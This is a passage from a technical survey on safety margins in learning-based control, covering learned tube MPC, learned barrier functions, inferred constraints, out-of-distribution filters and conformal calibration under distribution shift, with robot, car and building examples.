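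A theorem in the paper links the number of observations to the chance that the next disturbance falls outside the learned set. For a system with two state variables, about 1,155 observations keep this chance below 1% with 99.5% confidence. With fewer observations, the learned set is likely to be too small. In simulations of one car following another, the researchers started the controller close to the edge of the region where a plan existed. With 10 initial observations, it stayed within all its limits in 84% of 300 runs, and with 100 or more it did so in every run.

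The same group later let the cross-section change size along the plan, which makes the tube homothetic. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also lets the learned set shrink by different amounts in different directions, so it fits the observed disturbances more closely. In another car-following simulation with two starting states, a conventional tube based on the worst-case set had no feasible plan from either state. The learned homothetic tube stayed within its limits from both, while the earlier learned rigid tube exceeded its command limits from one. Learning adds computing time, mostly for recalculating the worst case from the learned set. The learned homothetic tube took an average of 0.24 seconds per step and the learned rigid tube 0.41, compared with 0.03 for the conventional tube.

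Both guarantees assume that the disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution and never leave the worst-case set. In the car-following problem, the disturbance includes the acceleration of the car ahead. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a fraction of a second later, so successive disturbances are not independent. If a more aggressive driver takes over, the distribution changes and the 1% figure no longer applies. The controller enlarges its set when a disturbance falls outside it, but by then the disturbance may already have left the controller without a feasible plan.

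### Tubes that shrink as the controller learns

Learning can also start from a set that is too large and remove what the data rule out. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, consider a linear system whose matrices A and B are unknown but lie in a known set. Like Kim and Sloth's polishing controller, theirs discards the values that each new measurement rules out. The controller treats the remaining uncertainty as part of the disturbance,

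w = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + d,

where  and B̂ are its current estimates and d is the external disturbance. As the set of possible values shrinks, so do w, the tube and the margin.

The true matrices always remain in the set, so the early tubes are too wide rather than too narrow. Dey and Bhasin also recalculate the feedback gain for each new estimate, so they do not need a single gain that works for every possible system. If a new estimate produces a planning problem with no solution, the controller goes back to the previous estimate, which preserves recursive feasibility.

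The term (B − B̂)u covers errors that multiply the command, which ISSf alone does not cover. Since commands are limited, the disturbance stays bounded even if the brakes have only a quarter of their expected effect. But it could then be as large as three quarters of the expected effect of the strongest braking command, and the resulting tube might leave no feasible plan.

Like Fisher and colleagues, Dey and Bhasin assume that the true parameters never change. They also assume that the bound on d is correct. If either assumption fails, the tube may be too narrow. New measurements may then rule out every parameter value left in the set, and an empty set would prove that an assumption had failed. But the set can also exclude the true parameters without being empty, and then the controller gets no such warning.

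### Tubes predicted by neural networks

*Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou, 2020) trains a neural network to predict how the width of the tube changes from one step to the next in systems without a reliable linear model. With a 95% target, the training penalty for a width that is too small is 19 times the penalty for one that is too large by the same amount, so the penalty is lowest when the true error stays within the predicted width 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can also set the width from past errors.

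On a simple simulated vehicle, the learned tubes were slightly narrower than bounds calculated for worst-case noise. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which rarely contained worst-case noise sequences. Random noise tends to push in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas an adversary could push the same way at every step. A tube learned from random noise may therefore be too narrow to contain the error an adversary causes, even if no single push is unusually large.

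The researchers also widen the tube in unfamiliar situations. They train a second output of the network to stay near zero on inputs like the training data and to grow on inputs further away, and the controller multiplies the tube width by a factor that increases with this output. This helped most when the network had little training data. The method responds directly to distribution shift, but its guarantee assumes that the second output measures unfamiliarity correctly. They also set the strength of the widening and the maximum width by hand.

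A learned tube can match a conventional one with a smaller margin, at least when conditions stay the same. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins*, trained a network as a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that helps to control it. The network predicts the median future path along with an upper and a lower quantile, and the planner keeps the quantiles within the limits. The researchers tested it on a simulated linear system with two state variables and random noise in its commands. To make the test hard, they set a target path that ran along one limit and beyond another. They ran each controller 1,000 times and recorded the share of runs in violation at the worst time step:

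| Controller | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| MPC with no margin | 56.3% |
| MPC with a conventional worst-case tube | 6.2% |
| MPC with a learned quantile tube | 5.8% |

Without a margin, a failure rate near one half is expected, because a path planned along the limit can easily end up on either side of it. Both tubes prevented most of the failures. Their failure rates differed by only four runs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The learned tube's advantage was that it stayed closer to the limit with a similar failure rate. The conventional tube could not prevent every failure because normally distributed noise has no maximum, so no finite tube can contain every possible error.

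Both tubes came close to the target of a 95% chance of satisfying each limit at each step. But because a run contains many steps, the share of runs that break a limit at some point may be higher than the table suggests. If failures at different steps were independent, a 5% chance of failure per step would produce at least one failure in 64% of 20-step runs.

The network also learned from 422,000 simulated steps of the same system with the same noise, so the comparison does not test distribution shift. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may not generalize to disturbances absent from the training data, and they do not prove recursive feasibility.

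They also measured how much a margin reduces tracking accuracy, in a simulation of a machine that builds metal parts by melting material with a laser. The controller had to follow a target temperature while keeping the depth of the molten metal between two limits. On a scale where 1 means perfect temperature tracking, it scored 0.973 with no depth limits, 0.826 with the limits but no margin, and 0.692 with both limits and margin. Adding the margin lowered the score by almost as much as imposing the limits did. When the laser was about to switch off at the end of a layer, no plan could maintain the minimum depth, so the researchers relaxed that limit.

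### Keeping the limits on a model that does not learn

Aswani and colleagues keep safety independent of the learned model. Their controller feeds the same planned commands into two models. A learned model, updated as data arrive, predicts performance, while the original linear model, with its fixed error bound W, determines whether the plan satisfies the tightened limits. If the learned model is wrong, the system may perform badly, but it will stay within its limits as long as the true dynamics differ from the linear model by no more than W.

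Using the learned model to set the limits could even require a larger margin. Suppose learning can add any correction from a set P to the linear model. The true system may differ from the linear model by anything in W, so in the worst case it may differ from the learned model by anything in the larger set W ⊕ P. A designer could use a smaller set only with some assurance that the learned corrections were accurate.

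The drawback of this separation is that the margin never shrinks, however much data the controller collects. The separation also leaves open how to determine W. Aswani and colleagues suggest calculating it from the errors that remain after fitting the linear model to data. But those errors, like the truck's measured braking lag, reflect only the conditions in which they were recorded.

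## Margins for errors in the learned boundary itself

Barrier controllers and tubes keep a system away from a boundary whose position the designer already knows. A robot that learned the boundary from examples has only an estimate of its position. A tube around the planned path does not help if that estimate is wrong, so the designer needs a separate margin for error in the estimate.

### Covering the gaps between samples

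Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, show how to calculate such a margin for a system with known dynamics. Their program learns a barrier function h from an expert's safe demonstrations. They test the barrier condition in each state with the action that the expert took there:

q(x) = dh/dt + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The program can check this only at a finite number of sampled states, but the system also passes through the states in between.

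Suppose that every state in some region lies within a distance r of a checked sample. Suppose also that q has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that q changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If xᵢ is the sample nearest to a state x, then

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L|x − xᵢ| ≥ q(xᵢ) − Lr.

If training ensures that q is at least Lr at every sample, q cannot be negative anywhere in the region. The margin is therefore Lr.

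For example, suppose the warehouse robot's q depends only on its distance from a person and changes by at most 2 units per metre. With samples every 0.1 metres, no state is more than 0.05 metres from a sample, so the margin is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If q is 0.12 at a sample, it is still at least 0.02 halfway to the next one. If q is 0.08, it could fall to −0.02 between samples, even though every check succeeded.

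Robey and colleagues use the same argument to position the boundary. They surround the demonstrated region with a thin layer of artificial samples and require h to be clearly negative there, so the learned safe set cannot extend beyond the data. Further inside, they require h to be clearly positive. Because h can change only gradually, the boundary lies some distance inside the data.

In a test with two state variables, the expert's data filled a ring around the origin with radii of 0.13 and 0.47. The spacing of the artificial samples gave an r of 0.033, and h had to be at most −0.3 at each sample. The argument then holds if the slope of h stays below 0.3/0.033, or about 9. The learned safe set was a narrower ring, with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, which covers roughly half the area of the data. The true limits were farther out, at 1 for each variable, so the hole in the middle of the ring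 was also safe. Robey and colleagues suggest leaving out the artificial samples in such a hole, because the system cannot get from there to an unsafe state without crossing the learned safe set.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A 4-metre range of distances needs 40 samples at 0.1-metre spacing. Adding speed, also with 40 values, raises the number to 1,600. Six such variables would need 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion, if r is the largest difference in any one variable. Halving the margin without changing L means halving r, which multiplies the number of samples by 64 in six dimensions. Demonstrations can reduce the number of samples needed by showing which part of the state space matters.

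Robey and colleagues also tested a six-variable problem in which two aircraft had to avoid each other. In simulations from every starting position they tried, the learned barriers kept the aircraft apart, but these simulations did not check the theorem's conditions. The barrier was a neural network, and calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally intractable in general. A simple upper bound is loose, so it makes the margin larger than necessary. The barrier condition also depends on the network's gradient, and the only general method they knew for bounding how fast the gradient changes was sampling. Sampling can miss the steepest point and make the margin too small. Even in the two-variable test, they calculated slopes only at the samples.

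The theorem guarantees nothing outside the covered region, because no nearby sample limits how low q can be. In the two-variable test, paths that started well outside the region still moved into the safe set, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A change in dynamics undermines the argument inside the region too. On a wet floor, the expert's braking has less effect, so even the values of q at the samples are wrong. The margin Lr covers only error in the learned boundary, so the wet floor requires a further allowance.

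### Inferred limits include the demonstrator's brakes

A program that infers a limit from what an expert avoids may infer a different limit from the one the expert had in mind. A driver who never hits a tree also never approaches one so fast that a crash becomes unavoidable. Control theorists call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the backward reachable tube. It includes the failure states themselves. Unlike the tubes around a planned path, it is a region to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that constraint inference recovers this larger set under ideal conditions.

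An expert who never fails cannot enter the backward reachable tube, since every course of action from there leads to failure. A rule against failing and a rule against entering the tube therefore permit the same behaviour, and no set of safe demonstrations can distinguish them. The inference program then compares the expert with a learner that has no constraint, and gives each state the score

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

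where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. If the learner sometimes visits every state and the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the score is infinite inside the tube and finite elsewhere. A real expert leaves many safe states unvisited, which adds errors to the inferred boundary.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle despite disturbances. The agile car could reverse faster than the disturbances could push it forward, while the other could barely reverse. From about 200 demonstrations for each car, the program inferred a region that nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and a larger one for the other. Both regions resembled the backward reachable tubes that the researchers calculated directly. The researchers suggest that earlier work missed the distinction between the obstacle and the tube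 because it often used agile systems, for which the two are almost the same.

For example, two warehouse robots might have to stay at least one metre from a stationary person. One brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s², so they need 0.33 and 1.00 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At that speed, demonstrations by the robot with strong brakes imply that braking must start 1.33 metres from the person, and demonstrations by the other imply 2.00 metres. If the robot with weak brakes copies the 1.33-metre limit and brakes only when it gets there, it stops 0.33 metres from the person. If the robot with strong brakes copies the 2.00-metre limit, it starts braking 0.67 metres earlier than necessary.

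A robot that plans its whole path can avoid the first problem. The inferred limit shrinks to one metre as the robot slows to a stop, and a planner with a correct model of the weak brakes would calculate that the robot must start braking at 2.00 metres to meet it. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a limit from a very agile system works for a less agile one if the new system optimizes its policy again with its own dynamics. This does not justify adding the old limit to an existing policy without optimizing that policy again.

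Before adding a margin, the designer therefore has to know which system's stopping distance the inferred limit already includes. Adding the full stopping distance would count it twice, while adding nothing could leave a robot with weaker brakes unprotected. Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the inferred constraints forbid. Those states should approximate the true failure set, from which a designer could calculate the right limit for each system.

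### An optimizer finds the permissive errors

A learned boundary can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to optimize against. The planner goes around areas that the boundary wrongly excludes and takes shortcuts through areas that it wrongly allows.

Suppose the learned boundary is off by a random distance at each place, and these errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. If the robot passes one place at random, the expected error is zero. But if a planner compares 100 places and chooses the one where the boundary seems to allow the closest approach, the boundary there will be too permissive by about 0.13 metres on average, or 0.19 metres if it compares 10,000 places. A margin of one standard deviation would be enough at 84% of the places, but usually not at the one the planner picks.

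The covering argument avoids this problem because it bounds the error at every state in the region, including the one an optimizer would choose. Average error on held-out data provides no such bound.

Errors in a learned model of the dynamics can have the same effect. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data included no examples of the car entering one of these regions. When the researchers had the model predict a path into that region, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place outside it. A safety filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

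A filter can also create its own distribution shift, because it changes the system's actions and therefore which states the system visits (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*). Researchers often respond by collecting new data with the filter running and retraining it, but this can be expensive or dangerous. The alternative is to make the filter conservative about anything its existing data do not cover.

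A simple way to make a learned filter more cautious is to penalize it more in training for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one, as Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) do in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*. Their filter also checks whether an action will keep the system in the safe set for a short time. Checking further ahead adds margin, but the filter can end up rejecting every action. The unequal penalties apply only to sampled states, so they do not directly control errors elsewhere.

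### Barriers that keep a system near its data

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a barrier that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, using only safe demonstrations. The method first trains a neural network to estimate which actions the demonstrators tended to take in each state. It then samples random actions, keeps those to which the network assigns low probability, and uses a learned model to predict the state one step after each. It labels these predicted states unsafe and trains the barrier to be positive on the demonstrated states and negative on the predicted ones.

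In two simulated tests, the filter received only camera images. In the first, a robot headed straight for its goal in a room with an obstacle. The filter cut the time the robot spent hitting the obstacle or outside the room's limits from 46.7% to 0.28%. In the second, a car whose controller only drove straight ahead had to follow a corridor with four right-angled turns. The filter cut the time in collision from 81% to 1.56%. A simpler filter that only blocked unlikely actions reached 2.48% in the room and 8.78% in the corridor at its strictest setting, but it changed the original commands much more.

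Neither original controller accounted for the obstacles, which left a lot of room for improvement. Training also favors a barrier that meets its conditions by a small margin at each training point, but nothing shows that this margin covers the gaps between the points. The filter therefore has no guarantee of keeping the system near its data, as Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge.

Tabbara and Sibai use a less drastic method, the conservative control barrier function. Their training data include states labelled safe and unsafe. At each safe state, the program samples random actions, predicts the next states, and adds a penalty that lowers the barrier's highest values among them. Other training terms keep values high at safe states in the data, so the penalty mainly lowers values at unfamiliar states. An unfamiliar state can still count as safe, but only if the other terms raise its value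 enough to offset the penalty.

They compared this filter with an ordinary learned barrier and with their own version of the in-distribution barrier. The navigation figures below are averages over the two controllers they tested both with and without filters. Swimmer and Hopper are simulated robots with speed limits, and a cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Filter | Collisions in image-based navigation | Goals reached in image-based navigation | Swimmer cost | Hopper cost |
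|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 95% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 11% | 73% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| In-distribution barrier | 12% | 97% | 5.1 | 2.2 |

The ordinary barrier made Swimmer less safe than it was with no filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the states Swimmer reached in use may have differed more from its training data. The conservative barrier had the lowest collision rate and costs, and it reduced the average reward only slightly. But it was unreliable with one of the five controllers, for which the cost stayed above 1 on both robots. The method also has no formal guarantee.

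The in-distribution barrier did far worse here than in the experiments by Castañeda and colleagues. Tabbara and Sibai found it sensitive to the threshold for calling an action unlikely. In a version of the navigation task without images, the training paths ran close together, so an unlikely action from one path often led to a state on another. As a result, the program labelled safe states from its own data as unsafe. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, so it may not show the in-distribution barrier at its best, but it does show that whether the filter works can depend on how "unfamiliar" is defined.

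### Looking ahead for unfamiliar states

A controller can choose a familiar action now and still end up where every available action is unfamiliar. Suppose one action has a probability density of 0.5 in the training data but leads to states where no action has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of 0.3 and lets the system stay at 0.3 indefinitely. A filter that requires a density of at least 0.2 at the current step accepts both actions.

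Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by giving each action the lowest density that the system will meet later, assuming that it makes the best possible choices from then on. If P(s, a) is the density of action a in state s, the model is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of [max over time of −log P(s_t, a_t)].

The controller must keep G at or below −log c, where c is the lowest acceptable density. In the example, the first action now counts as 0.01 and the second as 0.3, so only the second passes. The method is closely related to the backward reachable tube, but with entering an unfamiliar state in place of failing. To calculate G, a program starts from −log P and repeatedly raises the value of any action whose best successor has a higher value.

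The data determine how much freedom this leaves. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards if left alone. When the data came from random actions centred on doing nothing, the system could stay in the densest part of the data only within a very small region. That region was almost as large as the dense part itself when the data came from a controller that steadied the system.

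In the main experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop to a target, using a planner with a learned model of the dynamics. With a loose density threshold, the planner exploited errors in the model and the robot fell over. With a moderate threshold, the robot reached the target. With a strict threshold, it stayed near the model's training data by standing still, so it never reached the target. The threshold acts as a safety margin here, and the designer has to find the useful range by experiment.

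The method performed better than limiting the density one step at a time in hopping, a simulated lunar landing and glucose control. But it also has to learn G from the same limited data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) acknowledges that the learned G can itself suffer from distribution shift, which weakens the guarantee in proportion to the learning error.

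Seo and colleagues look ahead in a similar way, but measure unfamiliarity by how much several learned models disagree about what will happen next. Their filter treats high disagreement as a failure and steers the system away from states that lead to it. They set the threshold at a quantile of the disagreement on familiar data, which limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts dangerous unfamiliar ones. They tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, including while a person used the arm to play Jenga. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues describe a related filter that users can adapt with an image of what to avoid. They calibrate the measure of similarity to that image, but assume that errors in the learned prediction of future safety are small.

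### When the safe action is unfamiliar

Staying near the data can rule out safe behaviour. If every demonstrator passed people on the left, a filter of this kind may prevent the robot from passing on the right, even from three metres away. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-OCBF* that barriers tied closely to their training data consistently underestimate the true safe set, because they do not account for how the system could move from one state to the next.

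The objection matters most when conditions change. On a wet floor, the robot should slow down much earlier than any demonstrator did on a dry one. A barrier that treats early braking as unfamiliar may push the robot back towards its usual speed, which is now dangerous. Even a familiar combination of position and speed can become unsafe when the brakes lose their grip.

Tayal and colleagues try to recover some of the lost freedom without trusting predictions about actions that nobody took. Their barrier gives each state a value based on the least safe point on the path ahead. Averaging these values over the demonstrated paths would treat every careless move by a demonstrator as unavoidable. Suppose some drivers starting from the same state turned away from a wall in time and others scraped it. The average would make that state look dangerous, even though the first group showed that it was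 safe. Their training method therefore gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data, which enlarges the safe set.

In experiments, the method produced substantially fewer violations than earlier methods while maintaining good task performance. Its guarantee covers one step at a time and assumes no learning errors, so a real system would still need a margin for such errors. The data also provide no evidence about actions they don't include, so the method cannot learn from dry-floor demonstrations alone that the robot should brake earlier on a wet floor.

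## Margins calibrated from data, and what a shift does to them

Most of the margins described so far depend on a bound that the engineer must assume, such as the largest disturbance or the steepest slope of a learned function. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from a ranking of past errors. It works with any predictor, even a poor one, and needs no model of how the errors arise. But it assumes that deployment resembles the conditions in which the engineer collected those errors.

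### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts how far from a person it will stop, and sometimes it stops closer than predicted. The engineer wants a margin that this shortfall will exceed in at most α = 5% of runs. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data:

1. Set aside n runs that played no part in training, say 99.
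2. Record the shortfall in each run.
3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 95th.
4. Use this value as the margin, so the robot plans to stop one metre plus the margin from a person.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the order of the 99 old runs and one new run carries no information, a property called exchangeability that independent runs under the same conditions have. The new run's shortfall is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore within the margin. With 18 old runs, the margin would have to be the 19th-lowest shortfall, which does not exist, so a 5% target requires at least 19.

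Successive errors within a run are rarely exchangeable, since one bad estimate tends to follow another. Engineers can avoid this problem by scoring each run by its largest error. The guarantee then covers the whole run instead of a single step.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give too small a margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by calibrating for a failure rate of α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, that rate is 6.1% with 1,000 runs and 1.3% with 200. With fewer than 150 runs, no finite margin meets the target.

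### Tightening a building's temperature limits

Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, used this method to tighten constraints in a simulated apartment building. The controller adjusts four thermostats every 15 minutes to reduce the electricity bill while keeping eight zones between 19 and 24 °C. A neural network predicts the temperatures up to an hour ahead, in four stages. The researchers calibrated a separate margin for each stage, using the largest error in any zone as the score and a target of 99%.

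For one controller, the margins were 1.17, 1.73, 2.09 and 2.35 °C. At the fourth stage, the predicted temperatures therefore had to stay between 21.35 and 21.65 °C. The researchers tested three kinds of controller in a cold January week, with settings that deliberately pushed them towards the limits. The violations below are in degree-hours, the number of degrees outside the limits multiplied by the time spent there:

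| Controller | Violation without margins | Violation with margins | Increase in bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 15.3 | 0.09 | 2.9% |
| Neural policy, with a separately trained model | 55.4 | 0 | 25.4% |
| Neural policy, with a jointly trained model | 277.1 | 0 | 24.6% |

A margin above 2.5 °C leaves no permitted temperature. With joint training, 76 of 80 settings left some permitted range at every stage of a one-hour plan, but only 4 did so for a two-hour plan. With separate training, all 16 settings did so for both plans. Joint training still gave a smaller average margin at the first stage, 1.15 °C compared with 1.67 °C for separate training. This helped Xu and colleagues certify a higher probability of staying within the limits for the next 15 minutes, with a median lower bound of 81% for joint training and zero for separate training.

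The 99% guarantee for these margins depends on calibration and deployment errors being exchangeable, so it includes no bound for distribution shift. The margins were calibrated on recorded thermostat settings, but in use the controller chooses its own. If its choices lead to temperatures that are rare in the records, the guarantee may no longer hold.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Suppose this distance between calibration and deployment is at most ε. One possible event is that the error exceeds the margin. If its probability is at most α in calibration, it is at most α + ε in deployment. To keep the failure rate at α after the shift, the engineer must therefore calibrate for α − ε:

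margin = the (1 − α + ε) quantile of the calibration errors.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that this is the exact worst case, so no smaller margin covers every shift of size ε. The table shows the result for α = 5% when the calibration errors are normally distributed around zero and only errors in one direction are dangerous:

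| Shift ε | Calibrate for | Margin (standard deviations) | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.64 | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 1.75 | 24 |
| 3% | 2% | 2.05 | 49 |
| 4% | 1% | 2.33 | 99 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 999 |
| 5% | 0% | no finite margin | – |

A shift of 3% raises the margin by only a quarter, but the margin grows without limit as the shift ε approaches α. A shift of 5% can turn one case in twenty into an arbitrarily large error, which no fixed margin can cover. The largest finite margin is also hard to estimate, because with 999 calibration cases it is the largest error among them, which can vary a lot between calibration sets.

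Total variation measures how many cases change, regardless of how much each one changes. If the floor is wet in 3% of the robot's runs and nothing else changes, ε is at most 3%, however badly the robot brakes in those runs. If the floor is always wet, ε may be close to 1, and the formula gives no finite margin even though the extra stopping distance is only 0.57 metres.

It can therefore also exaggerate a small change that affects every case. Adding a tenth of a standard deviation to every error produces a total variation distance of about 4%, which raises the required margin from 1.64 to 2.32 standard deviations. A margin of 1.74 would be enough. Aolaritei and colleagues deal with this by allowing for both kinds of change:

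margin = the (1 − α + ε) quantile + b,

where b is the most that any error can grow in the cases that change only slightly, and ε is the share of cases that can change arbitrarily.

They tested this on image classifiers by adding noise to the test images and changing some of the labels. The ordinary method lost coverage, while the corrected one kept it above the 90% target. But the researchers had created the shift, so they could set ε to the share of labels they had changed. They also ran tests on photographs of wild animals from new camera positions, where they tried many combinations of ε and b on labelled photographs. An engineer setting a margin in advance would not have labelled photographs from the new positions.

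The derivation uses only events of the form "the error is at most t", so ε can be the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of the errors. This distance is never larger than total variation, so it can give a stronger guarantee. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which it supports a 90% guarantee and a bound based on total variation supports none.

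*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the two distributions' densities. An engineer can estimate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the errors alone, but a standard bound requires about 18,000 deployment errors to estimate the new distribution to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With that many, the engineer could calibrate on them directly. A useful ε therefore usually has to come from knowing what causes the shift, such as how often someone mops the floor.

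### Weighting the calibration cases

If the engineer knows how the mix of situations will change, the calibration can take this into account. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_calibration(x),

where x is the input, meaning whatever the system observes before it acts. The margin is then the smallest r for which

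the total weight of cases with error at most r ≥ (1 − α) × (the total weight of all cases + w(x_new)).

If every weight is 1, this gives the ordinary rank. If difficult situations become more common, their errors get more weight and the margin grows.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration runs took place on a wet floor, but half of deployment runs will. Weighting each run by the ratio of its floor condition's share in deployment to its share in calibration gives each wet run a weight of 5 and each dry run a weight of about 0.56. The margin then depends heavily on the 100 wet runs, so it is less reliable than one based on 1,000 equally weighted runs. A common rule of thumb, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective sample size of 360. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a more extreme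 case, in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for the method. Each input must have the same distribution of errors in calibration and deployment, and there must be calibration data wherever the system will operate. The robot satisfies the first condition only if x records whether the floor is wet. Otherwise the same x leads to a longer stop on a wet floor, and no weighting of dry runs can correct for that. The second condition fails if no calibration run took place on a wet floor, because the ratio is then infinite.

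When the engineer knows only a range for the new mix, they can set the margin for the worst mix in that range. For example, if a margin fails in 2% of dry runs and 20% of wet ones, and at most 30% of runs will be wet, it fails in at most 7.4% of runs overall. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) presents training algorithms that use bounds of this kind to enforce fairness limits on predictions about students. When the racial mix of students changed after deployment, the limits held with these algorithms but not with standard ones. The added protection usually reduced accuracy and required more data.

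Conditions may also drift gradually, in which case older errors should count for less. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a method in which the engineer chooses the weights without knowing any density ratio. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, so it is small if the cases most unlike the new one have little weight.

### Worst-case quantiles over a divergence ball

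Another approach covers every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. *Robust Validation* (2020) measures this distance with an f-divergence, the average over calibration cases of a convex function f of the density ratio. The distributions Q within radius ρ of the calibration distribution P satisfy

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(q/p)] ≤ ρ.

The worst-case margin is again an ordinary quantile of the calibration errors at a stricter level. To find this level, suppose that an error above the margin has probability a in calibration and α in deployment. For the chi-square divergence, where f(t) = (t − 1)², the smallest radius that allows this increase is

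ρ = (α − a)² / (a(1 − a)).

For α = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the solution is a = 1.35%, which requires a margin of 2.21 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed. For ρ = 1, a falls to 0.23% and the margin rises to 2.84 standard deviations.

The margin stays finite for every ρ, unlike the total variation margin, because the divergence rises steeply as rare errors become common. But these distributions can only change the frequency of situations that were possible in calibration. If every calibration run took place on a dry floor, even a very large ρ does not cover a wet one.

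Choosing ρ is also hard, since few engineers could say what chi-square distance a change of warehouse produces. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned it separately for each simulated shift, because existing procedures for estimating it were complex and relied on restrictive assumptions. Coverage was also very sensitive to ρ, which made it hard to find a value no larger than necessary.

### Updating the margin during deployment

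Adaptive methods need no advance bound on the shift. They change the margin as errors arrive, usually by adjusting the failure rate α_t used for calibration:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. Each failure lowers α_t and so widens the margin, while each success narrows it slightly. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. When α_t reaches zero, the margin becomes infinite, and the robot has to stop.

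In the long run, the share of failures approaches α whatever the shift, but early on it can be much higher. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers α_t by 0.0095, so a sudden shift can cause six failures in a row before the margin becomes infinite. With γ = 0.001 it can cause 53. With γ = 0.05 it can cause only two, but the margin then swings widely in normal operation.

Six failures may be acceptable if each is an uncomfortable room, but the long-run average offers little reassurance if each is a collision. The average can also hide failures that cluster in the most dangerous situations. The method works only if the system can observe its errors soon after they occur.

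### When the controller causes the shift

A calibrated margin, like a learned safety filter, can cause its own distribution shift, because the controller that uses the margin makes different errors from the controller that supplied the calibration data.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a margin calibrated under one controller makes the next controller unsafe. The system must keep x ≥ 0. The model predicts dx/dt = u, but the true system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so commands have the opposite effect. The calibration controller always commands u = −1, which moves x away from the limit, so every calibration run is safe. With runs that last one unit of time and a 5% target, the calibrated margin on the model error is about 6.3. At the limit, the new barrier controller must therefore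 command u ≥ 6.3 to be safe according to the model. The true system then crosses the limit at a speed of at least 6.3, and a larger margin would make it cross faster.

In the 2025 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this kind of shift by changing the controller in small steps. After each step they collect new errors, calculate their quantile q and set the next margin to

r_new = q + β × (change in the controller's commands),

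where β bounds how far a change in commands can alter other people's or robots' paths. The bound on the shift comes from assumed limits on how sharply everyone involved can react. The researchers also allow β to be estimated from data, but then the guarantee depends on the estimate.

The change in commands depends on the new margin, so r_new appears on both sides. If the new errors can change by at most κ for each unit of change in the margin, a safe solution when q is below the old margin is

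r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

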